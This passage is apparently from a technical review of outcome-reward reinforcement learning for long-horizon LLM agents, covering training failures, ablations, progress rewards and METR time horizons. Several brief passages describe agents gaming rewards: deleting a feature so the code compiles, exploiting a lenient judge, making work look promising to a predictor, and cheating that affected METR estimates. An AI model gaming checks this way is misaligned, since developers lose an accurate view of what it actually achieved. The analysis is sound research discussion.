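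In one experiment, keeping prepared sandboxes ready for grading cut the typical wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds. However, training steps after the first were only 8.7 seconds shorter on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer, so the experiment didn't establish a lasting speed-up.

Asynchronous training can leave the learner with outdated, or stale, data. If the learner updates the model every five minutes, an attempt that takes an hour began about twelve versions earlier, and the current model might act differently. Algorithms can correct for this by comparing the old and new probabilities, but small differences compound over a long text. If every token has become 0.1% more likely, a 10,000-token attempt has become about 22,000 times as likely. GRPO avoids such extreme numbers by clipping the ratio for each token separately,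 but this is only an approximation. Discarding old attempts would avoid the problem but would remove long episodes most often. Amazon's figures measure waiting time, not how much stale data harms learning.

Infrastructure can also change the reward, so correct code can earn a zero for reasons unrelated to what the agent did. Test conditions changed the verdicts on 15 of 500 correct reference patches, and 11 of these changes appeared when the environment blocked outgoing network traffic.

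### No single limit on length

These experiments show no single length at which training stops working. Training collapsed on Bandit with one turn and on the search task with four, while performance on TextCraft improved with up to 30 turns and the best web-search agent averaged 55 tool calls. The experiments also differed in model size (0.5 billion to 35 billion parameters), how often the starting model succeeded, and the number of attempts per task, any of which can change the point at which a run fails.

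| Failure | Symptom in the training logs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden reward collapse | The reward rises and then drops abruptly, and runs differ widely | Partly length, because a fixed baseline fits later turns badly |
| Echo trap | Rewards within a group become similar, then the average falls and updates suddenly grow | Task difficulty and the choice of model and algorithm, since it also occurs with one turn |
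| Entropy collapse | Entropy approaches zero and attempts become alike | Reinforcement of early successes; in the web-search run, a context limit |
| Template collapse | Entropy stays high, but the reasoning no longer depends on the task | Tasks that are too hard or too easy to give varied rewards |
| Truncated episodes | Many episodes reach the maximum length, then responses shorten and tool use falls | Context limit |
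| Cluttered context | The reward stays flat although most episodes produce an answer | Context management, which matters more as episodes lengthen |
| Vanishing grounding gradient | The share of necessary passages found stops rising, then the answer reward levels off | Task difficulty, mainly the number of passages needed |
| Slow episodes and stale data | The learner is idle, or trains on attempts from much older versions | Engineering, with delays that grow with length |

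## Can the stall be removed without rewarding intermediate steps?

Several of these failures depend on settings that developers choose, such as the number of attempts per task and the number of updates per batch. *Explore More, Drift Less* argues that with better settings, a pass-or-fail reward keeps working on tasks that take dozens of turns. Fu and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that the signal weakens exponentially as tasks get longer, argue that such tasks need rewards for partial progress. There is experimental evidence for both positions.

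### The case for more attempts

Small groups of attempts at a hard task often contain no success, and repeated training on a small set of tasks makes a model's attempts too similar. CANOPY, the recipe in *Explore More, Drift Less*, addresses both problems with existing techniques. It uses large groups, keeps the hardest tasks in the training set, makes one update per batch and adds a weak KL penalty.

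The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 90 AppWorld tasks, with 32 attempts per task in every step, a pass-or-fail reward and no cold start. Attempts averaged 42.5 turns and about 11,000 tokens. The run lasted 90 steps, or 259,200 attempts, and took 42 hours on 64 processors. The shares of tasks completed, in per cent, were:

| Model and limits in testing | Normal test, average | Normal test, best of four | Challenge test, average | Challenge test, best of four |
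|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 100 turns and 61,000 tokens | 32.4 | 58.9 | 19.7 | 37.7 |
| Trained, 50 turns and 32,000 tokens | 79.5 | 89.2 | 54.6 | 67.7 |
| Trained, 100 turns and 61,000 tokens | 83.2 | 93.5 | 66.1 | 82.5 |

"Best of four" means pass@4. The paper's headline scores, 86.9% on the normal test and 67.6% on the challenge test, come from single runs with the larger limits, so the averages are better estimates. The larger limits alone explain little of the gain, since they raised the untrained model's score on the normal test only from 22.8% to 32.4%.

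*Explore More, Drift Less* concludes that training added abilities the untrained model could not match with more attempts, because the trained model scores higher with one attempt (86.9%) than the untrained model does with four (58.9%). Four attempts are too few to show this, since base models in the mathematics experiments described earlier needed tens or hundreds to catch up. The paper also lists an average of 75.2% on the normal test for the same base model trained by imitation with a method called ESAT, so CANOPY's lead over good imitation training is much smaller than its lead over no training.

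To measure what each ingredient contributes, the researchers changed one setting at a time and trained again from the start:

| Version | Normal test, % | Change | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 79.5 | | 0.217 |
| Partial credit for each test passed | 77.7 | −1.8 | 0.194 |
| Loss averaged within each attempt first | 74.1 | −5.4 | 0.140 |
| Hardest tasks left out | 73.5 | −6.0 | 0.093 |
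| No KL penalty | 72.5 | −7.0 | 0.038 |
| 8 attempts per task | 63.1 | −16.4 | 0.156 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1 | −17.4 | 0.036 |

Each version was trained only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs. Random variation in testing alone gives a standard error of about half a point. The 1.8-point loss with partial credit is therefore only suggestive, but the two largest losses are hard to dismiss as noise.

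The causes of those two losses are less clear. The version with 8 attempts per task also ran for 90 steps, so it made only a quarter as many attempts in total. The paper calls a comparison with equal totals its most important missing check. The gap might shrink in such a comparison. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, four groups of 8, one in each of four steps, are as likely to include at least one success as one group of 32, because that chance depends only on the total number of attempts.

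The version with two updates per batch also made twice as many updates, each from half as many attempts. Either change could have lowered the score. This version's entropy ended about as low as that of the run without the KL penalty. That run had kept pace with the full recipe until about step 70, when its entropy collapsed and its score stopped rising.

Training on the hardest tasks helped when each task got 32 attempts. LOOP, the method behind the earlier AppWorld agent, had left these tasks out because they seemed to harm training. Groups of attempts with no success disappeared within about 10 training steps, and groups with only successes then became common. The hardest tasks kept producing groups with both successes and failures the longest, so they supplied much of the late training signal.

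Software faults mattered as much as any of these choices. Similar runs stalled near 47% while the AppWorld server was silently corrupting some episodes, and comparable recipes reached 73 to 74% after the researchers stabilised it. A broken environment can therefore cause a stall that looks like a limit of the reward.

The same principles worked for software repair. Training raised Qwen3.5-9B from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over four attempts. The 5,639 training tasks came from 1,667 repositories, none of which appears in the test. Here the reward also included the penalty mentioned earlier for producing no testable patch. The paper reports no ablations for this task, so how much each ingredient contributed here is unknown.

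### The case for rewarding progress

Fu and colleagues reward a model for reaching the intermediate results of a reference solution, which they call reasoning points. In one of their problems, Pine Ridge has 4 adult eagles, Beverly Forest has 4 more than Pine Ridge, and the model must find how many adult animals live in Beverly Forest. The reasoning points are the 4 eagles in Pine Ridge, the 8 eagles in Beverly Forest, the total of 8 adult animals in Beverly Forest, and the final answer in the required format.

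If $\phi(s)$ is the number of points the model has reached by stage $s$ of an attempt, the reward for the next segment of text is

$$\hat r_t = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

A segment that establishes two new points earns 2, and one that repeats old results earns 0. Different segments of the same attempt can therefore receive different advantages. The model can reach a point in any way, so it doesn't have to copy the reference solution.

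The model may also skip points. A point counts as reached once the model has reached everything that depends on it, so a correct final answer earns full credit even by a completely different route. The segment rewards add up to the final value of $\phi$, which is at most the total number of points. Only reaching the answer earns that maximum, so if some policy almost always reaches the answer, the best policies under this reward are the same as under an outcome reward (the paper's Proposition 4.1).

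The proposition compares only perfect policies. Among imperfect ones, the point reward can be higher for a model that never solves a problem than for one that solves half of them. Suppose each solution has 10 points. A model that always reaches 9 points but never finishes earns 9, while a model that solves half the problems and reaches 2 points on the rest earns 6 on average. In most of their experiments, Fu and colleagues reduce this effect by adding the ordinary outcome reward to the point reward.

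They tested the method on GSM-Infinite, which generates word problems of adjustable length. Difficulty is roughly the number of linked calculations between the given facts and the answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B separately at each difficulty on 400 million tokens, with 16 attempts per problem. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Training | Difficulty 8 | Difficulty 16 | Difficulty 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
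| None | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Outcome reward | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Reward for logically correct steps | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Points, one total for the whole attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points, separate reward for each segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

At difficulty 8, the outcome reward did slightly better than segment rewards. At difficulty 16, it barely improved the model, while segment rewards raised the success rate more than sevenfold. At difficulty 24, even a single reward for total partial progress hardly helped, and training needed to credit the specific segment that had made the progress.

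The point method also stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation and ignored attempts that hit the token limit. With the division restored, its score at difficulty 24 fell from 19.1% to 7.1%. Fu and colleagues don't report an outcome-only run with both changes, so part of the gap may come from these settings.

Results on real mathematics were mixed. Qwen3-4B trained with a limit of 8,192 tokens on competition-style problems, for which Google's Gemini 3 Flash had written reference solutions. In testing, the limit was 16,384 tokens. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@8, in per cent:

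| Training | Training problems | Test problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 / 29.2 | 41.6 / 74.5 | 51.0 / 74.0 | 34.6 / 56.9 |
| Imitation of the solutions | 21.0 / 60.9 | 26.4 / 65.1 | 9.8 / 24.6 | 6.0 / 17.5 |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 20.3 / 40.1 | 44.1 / 80.6 | 56.0 / 72.7 | 35.4 / 55.6 |
| Points | 25.8 / 45.2 | 45.9 / 80.7 | 53.5 / 74.8 | 37.9 / 59.8 |

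GRPO scored higher on AIME at pass@1, but only by 2.5 percentage points, which is less than one of the exam's 30 problems. The point method scored higher on HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. Training the model to imitate the same solutions badly hurt its performance on both competitions, so the solutions were much more useful as a source of rewards than as text to copy.

The advantage was clearer on 382 very hard problems. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them in 16 attempts of up to 8,192 tokens. Outcome-only training left its pass@1 at 16,384 tokens unchanged at 0.4%. Point rewards raised it to 3.5% with a training limit of 4,096 tokens and to 3.9% with a limit of 8,192. Pass@8 rose from 2.3% to 14.8% and 12.5%, respectively. These runs used the point reward alone, and about 95% of their attempts contributed to training, compared with 0.2% under the outcome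 reward.

Surprisingly, the shorter training limit gave the higher pass@8. Fu and colleagues found that the model trained with 8,192 tokens tended to guess an answer and stop early, and they suspect the limit caused this. At 4,096 tokens the starting model never finished a problem correctly, so it could earn rewards only through progress. At 8,192 it sometimes could finish, which made a quick guess worthwhile. A limit long enough for careful work should remove the incentive to guess. If this is right, training with intermediate rewards still requires a suitable length limit. But the evidence is thin, since the longer limit gave a slightly higher pass@1.

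### Rare successes and absent ones

The two sets of results may be compatible. More attempts should be enough when success is rare, because they produce some successes to reinforce, but the model needs extra information when success is practically absent. The table applies the formula for informative groups as a rough test. It uses each starting model's average success rate and treats all tasks as equally hard, which overstates the share of informative groups. All figures except the number of attempts are percentages.

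| Tasks | Success rate at the start | Attempts per task | Informative groups, at most | Success rate after training on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal test | 22.8 | 32 | almost 100 | 79.5 |
| AppWorld, normal test | 22.8 | 8 | 87 | 63.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 31.3 | 16 | almost 100 | 47.9 |
| GSM-Infinite, difficulty 8 | 13.4 | 16 | 90 | 68.4 |
| GSM-Infinite, difficulty 16 | 5.6 | 16 | 60 | 8.4 |
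| GSM-Infinite, difficulty 24 | 5.6 | 16 | 60 | 9.1 |
| Very hard mathematics | 0.4 | 16 | 6 | 0.4 |

The top and bottom rows of the table are consistent with each other. The untrained model already completed more than a fifth of the AppWorld tasks, so CANOPY's training did not start from a near-zero success rate. Its ablation therefore shows only that partial credit was unnecessary on tasks where success was fairly common.

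The GSM-Infinite result at difficulty 16 fits less well. A 5.6% success rate should make up to 60% of groups informative, yet outcome-only training gained less than three points. Guessing may be the reason, since GRPO reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a sound solution. If the model were equally likely to get each calculation right, independently of the others, its 13.4% score at difficulty 8 would fall to 1.8% at difficulty 16 and 0.2% at 24. It scored 5.6% at both. The answers in the paper's examples are small whole numbers, which a model can easily hit by luck. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the successes at difficulty 16 and more than nine-tenths of those at difficulty 24 came from unsound reasoning.

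More attempts would produce more sound solutions but also more lucky guesses, in the same proportion. AppWorld is different because its tests check the state of several apps, which an agent is very unlikely to get right by chance. Whether more attempts are enough therefore depends on how often the model solves the task properly and whether the verifier can distinguish those solutions from lucky guesses.

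Even so, the GSM-Infinite results don't prove that outcome rewards must fail at difficulty 16. If 1.8% of attempts are sound successes, a problem needs about 90 attempts for an 80% chance of one. At 0.2%, it needs about 670. Fu and colleagues used 16 attempts per problem. They also trained on only 400 million tokens, while CANOPY processed 3.5 billion, including prompts. An outcome-only run with 100 attempts per problem would be a fairer test of the claim that exploration is enough.

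A model can also lack a useful strategy even when it sometimes succeeds. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, wanted a model with an 8,000-token context to answer questions about much longer documents. The model could read one passage at a time and give subtasks to fresh copies of itself, but untrained models did this badly. Some tried to read the whole document in one context, and others passed the original question on unchanged. Sandlund judged that reinforcement learning explores too poorly to find a good way of dividing the work on a modest budget, and used imitation to teach one instead.

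Reinforcement learning after the imitation stage made the model drift toward simpler, less effective strategies, although a language model also judged the subagents' work. Sandlund gives no figures for this, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with Moonshot AI's experience that an outcome reward alone did not reliably teach Kimi K2.5 to delegate.

### Other ways to reach a first success

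Developers can also make the first successes easier to reach, for example by joining short problems into chains that get longer as the model improves. *h1* (2025) does this with mathematics problems and rewards only the final answer.

The GSM-Infinite results suggest why chaining short problems could work. Fu and colleagues trained on one difficulty at a time, so the model at difficulty 16 never practised on easier problems. Outcome-only training at difficulty 8 reached 68.4%. If that skill carried over fully and the calculations were independent, a model trained first at difficulty 8 would start at about 47% on difficulty 16 ($0.684^2$), above the 41.5% that segment rewards achieved there. Real transfer would probably be worse, since accuracy in the string-function experiments fell faster with length than independence predicts. Chaining also assumes that short problems can teach the skills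 a long task needs, so it would not help with skills that only long tasks require, such as noticing that an early design decision was wrong.

Hints make the task easier without changing the reward. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) gives software agents guidance after failed attempts and lets them try again. On the very hard mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues tested POPE, which puts the beginning of a reference solution in half of the prompts. It raised pass@1 from 0.4% to 1.2%, compared with 3.5% for point rewards. Longer hints might have worked better, since the prompts included only one paragraph of the solution and the researchers had chosen problems that the model could solve at least once when given ten paragraphs. All such methods depend on someone supplying good hints and on the model later managing without them.

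A third approach raises the time limit in stages. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained a model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours of clock time. The model first imitated thousands of episodes by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then went through reinforcement learning with limits of 2, 4 and finally 6 hours. On PaperBench, a benchmark for such reproductions, the results were:

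| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| General imitation training | 38.6 |
| After imitating long episodes | 55.9 |
| After training with a 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| After training with a 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| After training with a 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitating long episodes added 17.3 points, and reinforcement learning added 6.7. The largest gain came with the longest limit, but Liu and colleagues don't compare the stages with a run at a fixed limit, so some of the improvement may come from more training.

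The reward also gave credit for unfinished work, because a language model scored the code against a detailed rubric instead of marking it pass or fail. This made a 2-hour limit usable on a 12-hour task. With a pass-or-fail reward, almost every attempt that ran out of time would score zero, and the model would learn little from the early stages. Under that kind of reward, raising the time limit in stages works only if the early stages include tasks the model can finish in time.

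Context resets address a different obstacle, the growing text that an agent has to read. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, by Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), an agent records its plan and the facts it has confirmed, then decides when to clear everything else and continue from those notes. Each reset ends one segment of the attempt and starts another. If attempt $i$ earns a final reward $R_i$, every segment $j$ receives it:

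$$R_i^{\,j} = R_i$$

A useful note in the first segment can therefore earn credit for an answer that comes three segments later. But every segment in the attempt gets the same credit, so the method doesn't reveal which notes were useful.

It also changes the baseline, because Zhu and colleagues average over segments rather than attempts. Suppose one attempt succeeds in a single segment and another fails after five. The six rewards are one 1 and five 0s, so the successful segment gets an advantage of +2.24 and each failed segment gets −0.45. If the outcomes are swapped, each of the five successful segments gets only +0.45. Without resets, one success and one failure would get +1 and −1. The number of resets thus affects how strongly training reinforces each decision, and long successes get less per segment.

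The measured benefit of reinforcement learning was small. On 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, an agent based on Qwen3-8B scored 20.4% with prompting alone, 41.6% after imitating Claude Sonnet 4 and 42.8% after reinforcement learning. The score on the hardest level rose from 15.6% to 19.8%, but that level has only 12 questions, so the gain amounts to half a question. The reward combined a format check with a language model's judgement of the answer.

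Training on long episodes could use predicted outcomes instead of waiting for each attempt to finish. For a 12-hour task, a second model would estimate from the first two hours whether the attempt will succeed. But this predictor needs examples of both success and failure, so if every finished attempt has failed, it can learn only to predict failure. Even a good predictor could become less accurate as the agent changes, and the agent might learn to make its work look promising after two hours.

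### What intermediate rewards cost

Rewarding points along a reference solution requires a more capable model or a human expert who can already solve the task, which rules the method out for problems that nobody has solved. In the main mathematics experiment, Fu and colleagues kept 2,287 of 3,509 usable problems. For the rest, Gemini 3 Flash either did not reach the known answer or did not produce a usable list of points and their dependencies.

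A judge must also decide which points an attempt has reached. On GSM-Infinite, a Gemini model did this after each quarter of the token budget. Fu and colleagues checked the judge by giving the untrained Qwen3-1.7B increasingly long parts of the reference solutions to very hard mathematics problems. The judge's score should rise with Qwen's actual success rate. The rank correlation between the two was 0.856 with the chosen instructions and 0.768 with a standard rubric, so the wording of the instructions affects the reward.

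Different judges can disagree more widely. The judge Liu and colleagues used for training gave GPT-5's paper reproductions 60.7 points, while PaperBench's official judge gave them 52.3. Both judges ranked three models in the same order, but a model could still learn to exploit whatever the training judge scores too generously.

A model may also learn to collect intermediate rewards without getting closer to the goal. At difficulty 8, combining the outcome reward with a reward for logically correct steps reached 32.9%, less than half of what the outcome reward achieved alone. A calculation can be correct but irrelevant to the question. Point rewards avoid this by rewarding only results on the way to the answer, but they still needed the outcome reward. At difficulty 24, removing it cut their score from 19.1% to 6.3%, barely above the untrained model's 5.7% in that comparison. Fu and colleagues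 explain that the model learns from the outcome reward to format its answer and finish within the limit.

Milestone rewards for agents, as in *BEACON*, have the same problem. A milestone such as "the program compiles" is easy to check, but an agent can reach it by deleting the feature that caused the error. Preventing this requires a test of the feature, which may take as much work to write as the final check.

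## Do skills learned in short episodes carry over to longer tasks?

Developers usually want agents to do longer work than they can afford to train on. "Longer" can mean three different things:

- **A larger budget on the same tasks.** An agent that had 40 turns to repair a bug during training gets 100.
- **More dependent steps.** The repair now involves ten files instead of two, and each change has to fit the ones before it.
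- **A stream of tasks in an environment that nobody resets.** The agent repairs one bug after another in the same repository and has to work with whatever its earlier repairs left behind.

An agent may cope with one of these and not the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### More room on the same tasks

Allowing longer episodes often helps, as it did when the CANOPY agent got twice as many turns in testing. But it also helped the untrained model, so a gain from longer episodes doesn't show that training taught the agent to use the extra turns.

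In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested already-trained models on tasks in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools, allowing up to 200 steps per task. They found that each model solved more tasks as the cost limit rose, but that the gains leveled off. They suggest that the models, the agent software or both lack something needed for sustained progress.

To use a large budget well, an agent has to know when to stop. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, studied this in agents that work through a command line. These agents learned by imitation, so the results are only a comparison for outcome-only training. Qwen3-8B learned to reproduce sessions by DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers cut off after a set number of tokens. Each model then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench,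 a set of command-line tasks:

| Training cut-off, in tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 12,288 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Successes that included recovery from an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in all eight attempts | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Models trained with the shortest cut-off tended to give up too early, while those trained with the longest tended to persist too long. The latter averaged 12.7 rounds of commands per successful attempt, compared with 10.8 for models trained with a 12,288-token cut-off, but did not succeed more often.

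Dang and colleagues suggest that later parts of a session are harder to imitate because the situations in them vary more. They got better results by training first on short beginnings and then on the long continuations to which the resulting model already assigned the highest probability. With the longest cut-off, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. Outcome-only training has no teacher's session to cut off, so the best length in this study is not evidence of the best length for outcome-only training, where how long an agent keeps trying depends on the turn limit and any penalty for long attempts.

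### Carrying out a plan for many steps

An agent may do worse on a longer task because the task is harder to plan or because the agent makes more mistakes in carrying out the plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated these two causes by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In each turn, it got one word, looked up its number and added that to a running total. The words served as the plan, so the model didn't have to decide which numbers to add.

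All the models were nearly perfect on the first turn except the two smallest, which had 4 billion parameters each. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The models answered without writing any reasoning first. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task needed no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

Under the earlier model of independent steps that each succeed with probability $p$, the number of steps a model can complete with probability $s$ is

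$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

When a model's accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 138. Training that improves accuracy on short tasks by half a percentage point could therefore double the length of task a model can manage. Scores on short tasks can level off while this length keeps growing, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

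In the experiments, however, accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. If the total should be 40 but the model has 47, and the next word is worth 10, 57 counts as correct. The decline therefore doesn't come from earlier errors carrying over into later totals.

Accuracy may fall over a long task because the text grows or because the text contains mistakes. To separate these two possible causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone had some effect. The effect was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate. But accuracy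 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, even in larger models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, because the most likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors.

Self-conditioning would make short training episodes a poor preparation for long tasks. In short episodes, an agent that makes one mistake every 20 turns mostly trains with no earlier mistakes in its context. After 200 turns it would have about ten, and these could push its error rate above what it was in training.

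Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations:

- Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim at success instead of a likely continuation. During such training, a model's context contains its own mistakes, and attempts that recover from them earn the reward. A model that only imitates correct solutions gets no such practice.
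- The software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may work out each turn afresh. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

The other experiments give the second explanation some support. Removing earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason first. Asking a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem, and neither did prompting an ordinary model to write out its reasoning. No experiment compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning while handling its history the same way both times, so how much the reward contributed is unknown.

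In the running-sum task, a model can ignore its earlier answers because it still has the full list of words. But an agent that has sent an email or changed a database has to look at what it did to work out the current situation. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks, including ALFWorld and WebShop.

They then measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four words, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100. Some of this gap arises because R1 could write out the intermediate sums, which helped ordinary models too. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If each word were an independent step, these figures would correspond to accuracies per step of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage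 points per step could produce an 18-fold difference in length. But the developers trained these models in different and mostly unpublished ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of an outcome reward.

### Long texts outside the training domain

Training on long agentic episodes might improve a model's use of long texts in general, since an agent has to find the relevant lines among thousands of lines of code and tool output. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 8,000 software tasks, using GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward. One was the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, and the other was Klear-AgentForge-8B, which already had specialised training as a coding agent.

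They also tested their own method, ContextRL, which replaces 1,000 of these tasks with a different exercise. The model gets a bug report, the correct patch and two records of an agent's work, and has to choose the record that supports the patch. Both records come from the same version of the same repository and concern the same function or class, but they address different bugs. The code of the patches is hidden in both, so the model has to find the decisive evidence elsewhere. The scores, in per cent, were:

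| Model and benchmark | Before training | Outcome reward | ContextRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench Verified | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, LongBench v2 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, LongBench v2, long texts only | 27.8 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, needle in a haystack | 98.8 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| Klear-AgentForge-8B, SWE-bench Verified | 26.6 | 28.0 | 30.2 |
| Klear-AgentForge-8B, LongBench v2 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 29.6 |
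| Klear-AgentForge-8B, LongBench v2, long texts only | 21.3 | 24.1 | 28.7 |
| Klear-AgentForge-8B, needle in a haystack | 68.3 | 65.5 | 71.3 |

In the needle test, the model must retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. Both models scored lower on it after outcome-only training, though Qwen3-8B's drop of 0.3 points is too small to mean much. The LongBench v2 results were mixed. So the outcome reward did not reliably improve performance on long texts outside software, but the evidence that it did harm comes mainly from one model's needle score.

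The training also added only 1.2 and 1.4 points in its own domain, software repair. A run that barely improves software repair is unlikely to improve much else, and a more successful one might transfer better.

When Xu and colleagues turned ContextRL's pairs into ordinary training examples with an outcome reward, the examples added almost nothing, so the method's advantage does not come from the extra data alone. ContextRL directly trains the model to identify the text that supports an answer, which an outcome reward does not. This fits the earlier finding that models learned to select the right passages from long documents much better when they were rewarded for the selection.

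### Task length in human working time

The best-known measure of progress on longer tasks counts neither tokens nor turns. METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, uses skilled-human working time instead. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

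$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls with length. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the agent works for five hours. It may finish such a task in 20 minutes.

The estimates depend on which tasks are in the set. METR (2026) revised the set in January 2026 to include more long tasks. The change raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, to 214 minutes, and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, to 320 minutes. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

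Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore the latest of these models with a value inside the reliable range. METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are not robust either, because they depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. METR updates its list irregularly and skips some models, so a newer model's absence is not evidence about its ability.

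*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, links the rise in time horizons to reinforcement learning. It estimates that horizons have grown about tenfold per year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. The timing fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the revised task set, which lowered old estimates and raised new ones.

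Developers change several things at once between models, including the pretraining data, model size, imitation examples, rewards and agent software, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement on longer tasks comes from outcome rewards. A controlled test would train copies of one model on episodes of different lengths and compare them on tasks longer than any of them had practised. The experiments with nested string functions did something similar, but only for chains of up to eight steps.

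### Does the failure rate stay constant?

A second horizon, for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time, gives a hint about why agents fail. Toby Ord has proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ as its half-life:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

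This is the earlier model of $n$ equally reliable steps, with minutes in place of steps. Setting $P(t)$ to 0.8 gives

$$T_{80} = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32\,T_{50}$$

The formula that Sinha and colleagues derive for steps gives the same ratio.

On METR's original task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, the model predicts a 6% failure rate, while the fitted curve gives 20%. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore failed on short tasks far more often than its success on long ones would suggest.

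Taken at face value, the two horizons imply an average failure rate of 0.83% per minute up to 27 minutes and 0.18% per minute from 27 to 289 minutes. An agent might become less likely to fail later in a task, for example because most of its errors come from misunderstanding the task at the start. It might also notice and repair errors more easily in long tasks, which leave more time for testing.

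Differences between tasks could produce the same pattern even if the failure rate stayed constant within each task. Suppose 16% of the tasks at every length need something the agent can't do, such as reading a particular kind of file, and the agent works through the rest with a constant failure rate and a half-life of 386 minutes. Its success rate is then 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, matching the measured values.

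The method of measurement may also contribute. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters. A few failures on very short tasks, perhaps because of a faulty test or a misread instruction, flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and can raise the 50% horizon. Human time is also an imperfect measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. An agent may read in one turn a manual that takes a person an hour, while a task that takes a person ten minutes of careful clicking may give the agent dozens of chances to make a mistake.

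These explanations have different consequences for training. If the failure rate is constant, halving it on short tasks doubles the horizon at every level of success. In the example with the impossible tasks, halving the failure rate on the other tasks also doubles both horizons, but the success rate cannot exceed 84% however reliable the agent becomes on them. If the agent instead learned to do half of the impossible tasks, its 80% horizon would nearly triple, from 27 to 78 minutes, while its 50% horizon would grow by only 18%. Training on short episodes would help in either case if it covered the missing skills, but more practice of familiar skills would help only with the constant failure rate.

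### An environment that nobody resets

Outcome-only training normally starts every episode from a clean copy of the environment, so nothing the agent leaves behind can affect its reward once the episode is scored. An agent that fills a disk with temporary files, or fixes a bug in a way that makes the next one harder to find, is not penalized for it in training. In a stream of tasks in the same environment, this behavior would hurt its performance on later tasks.

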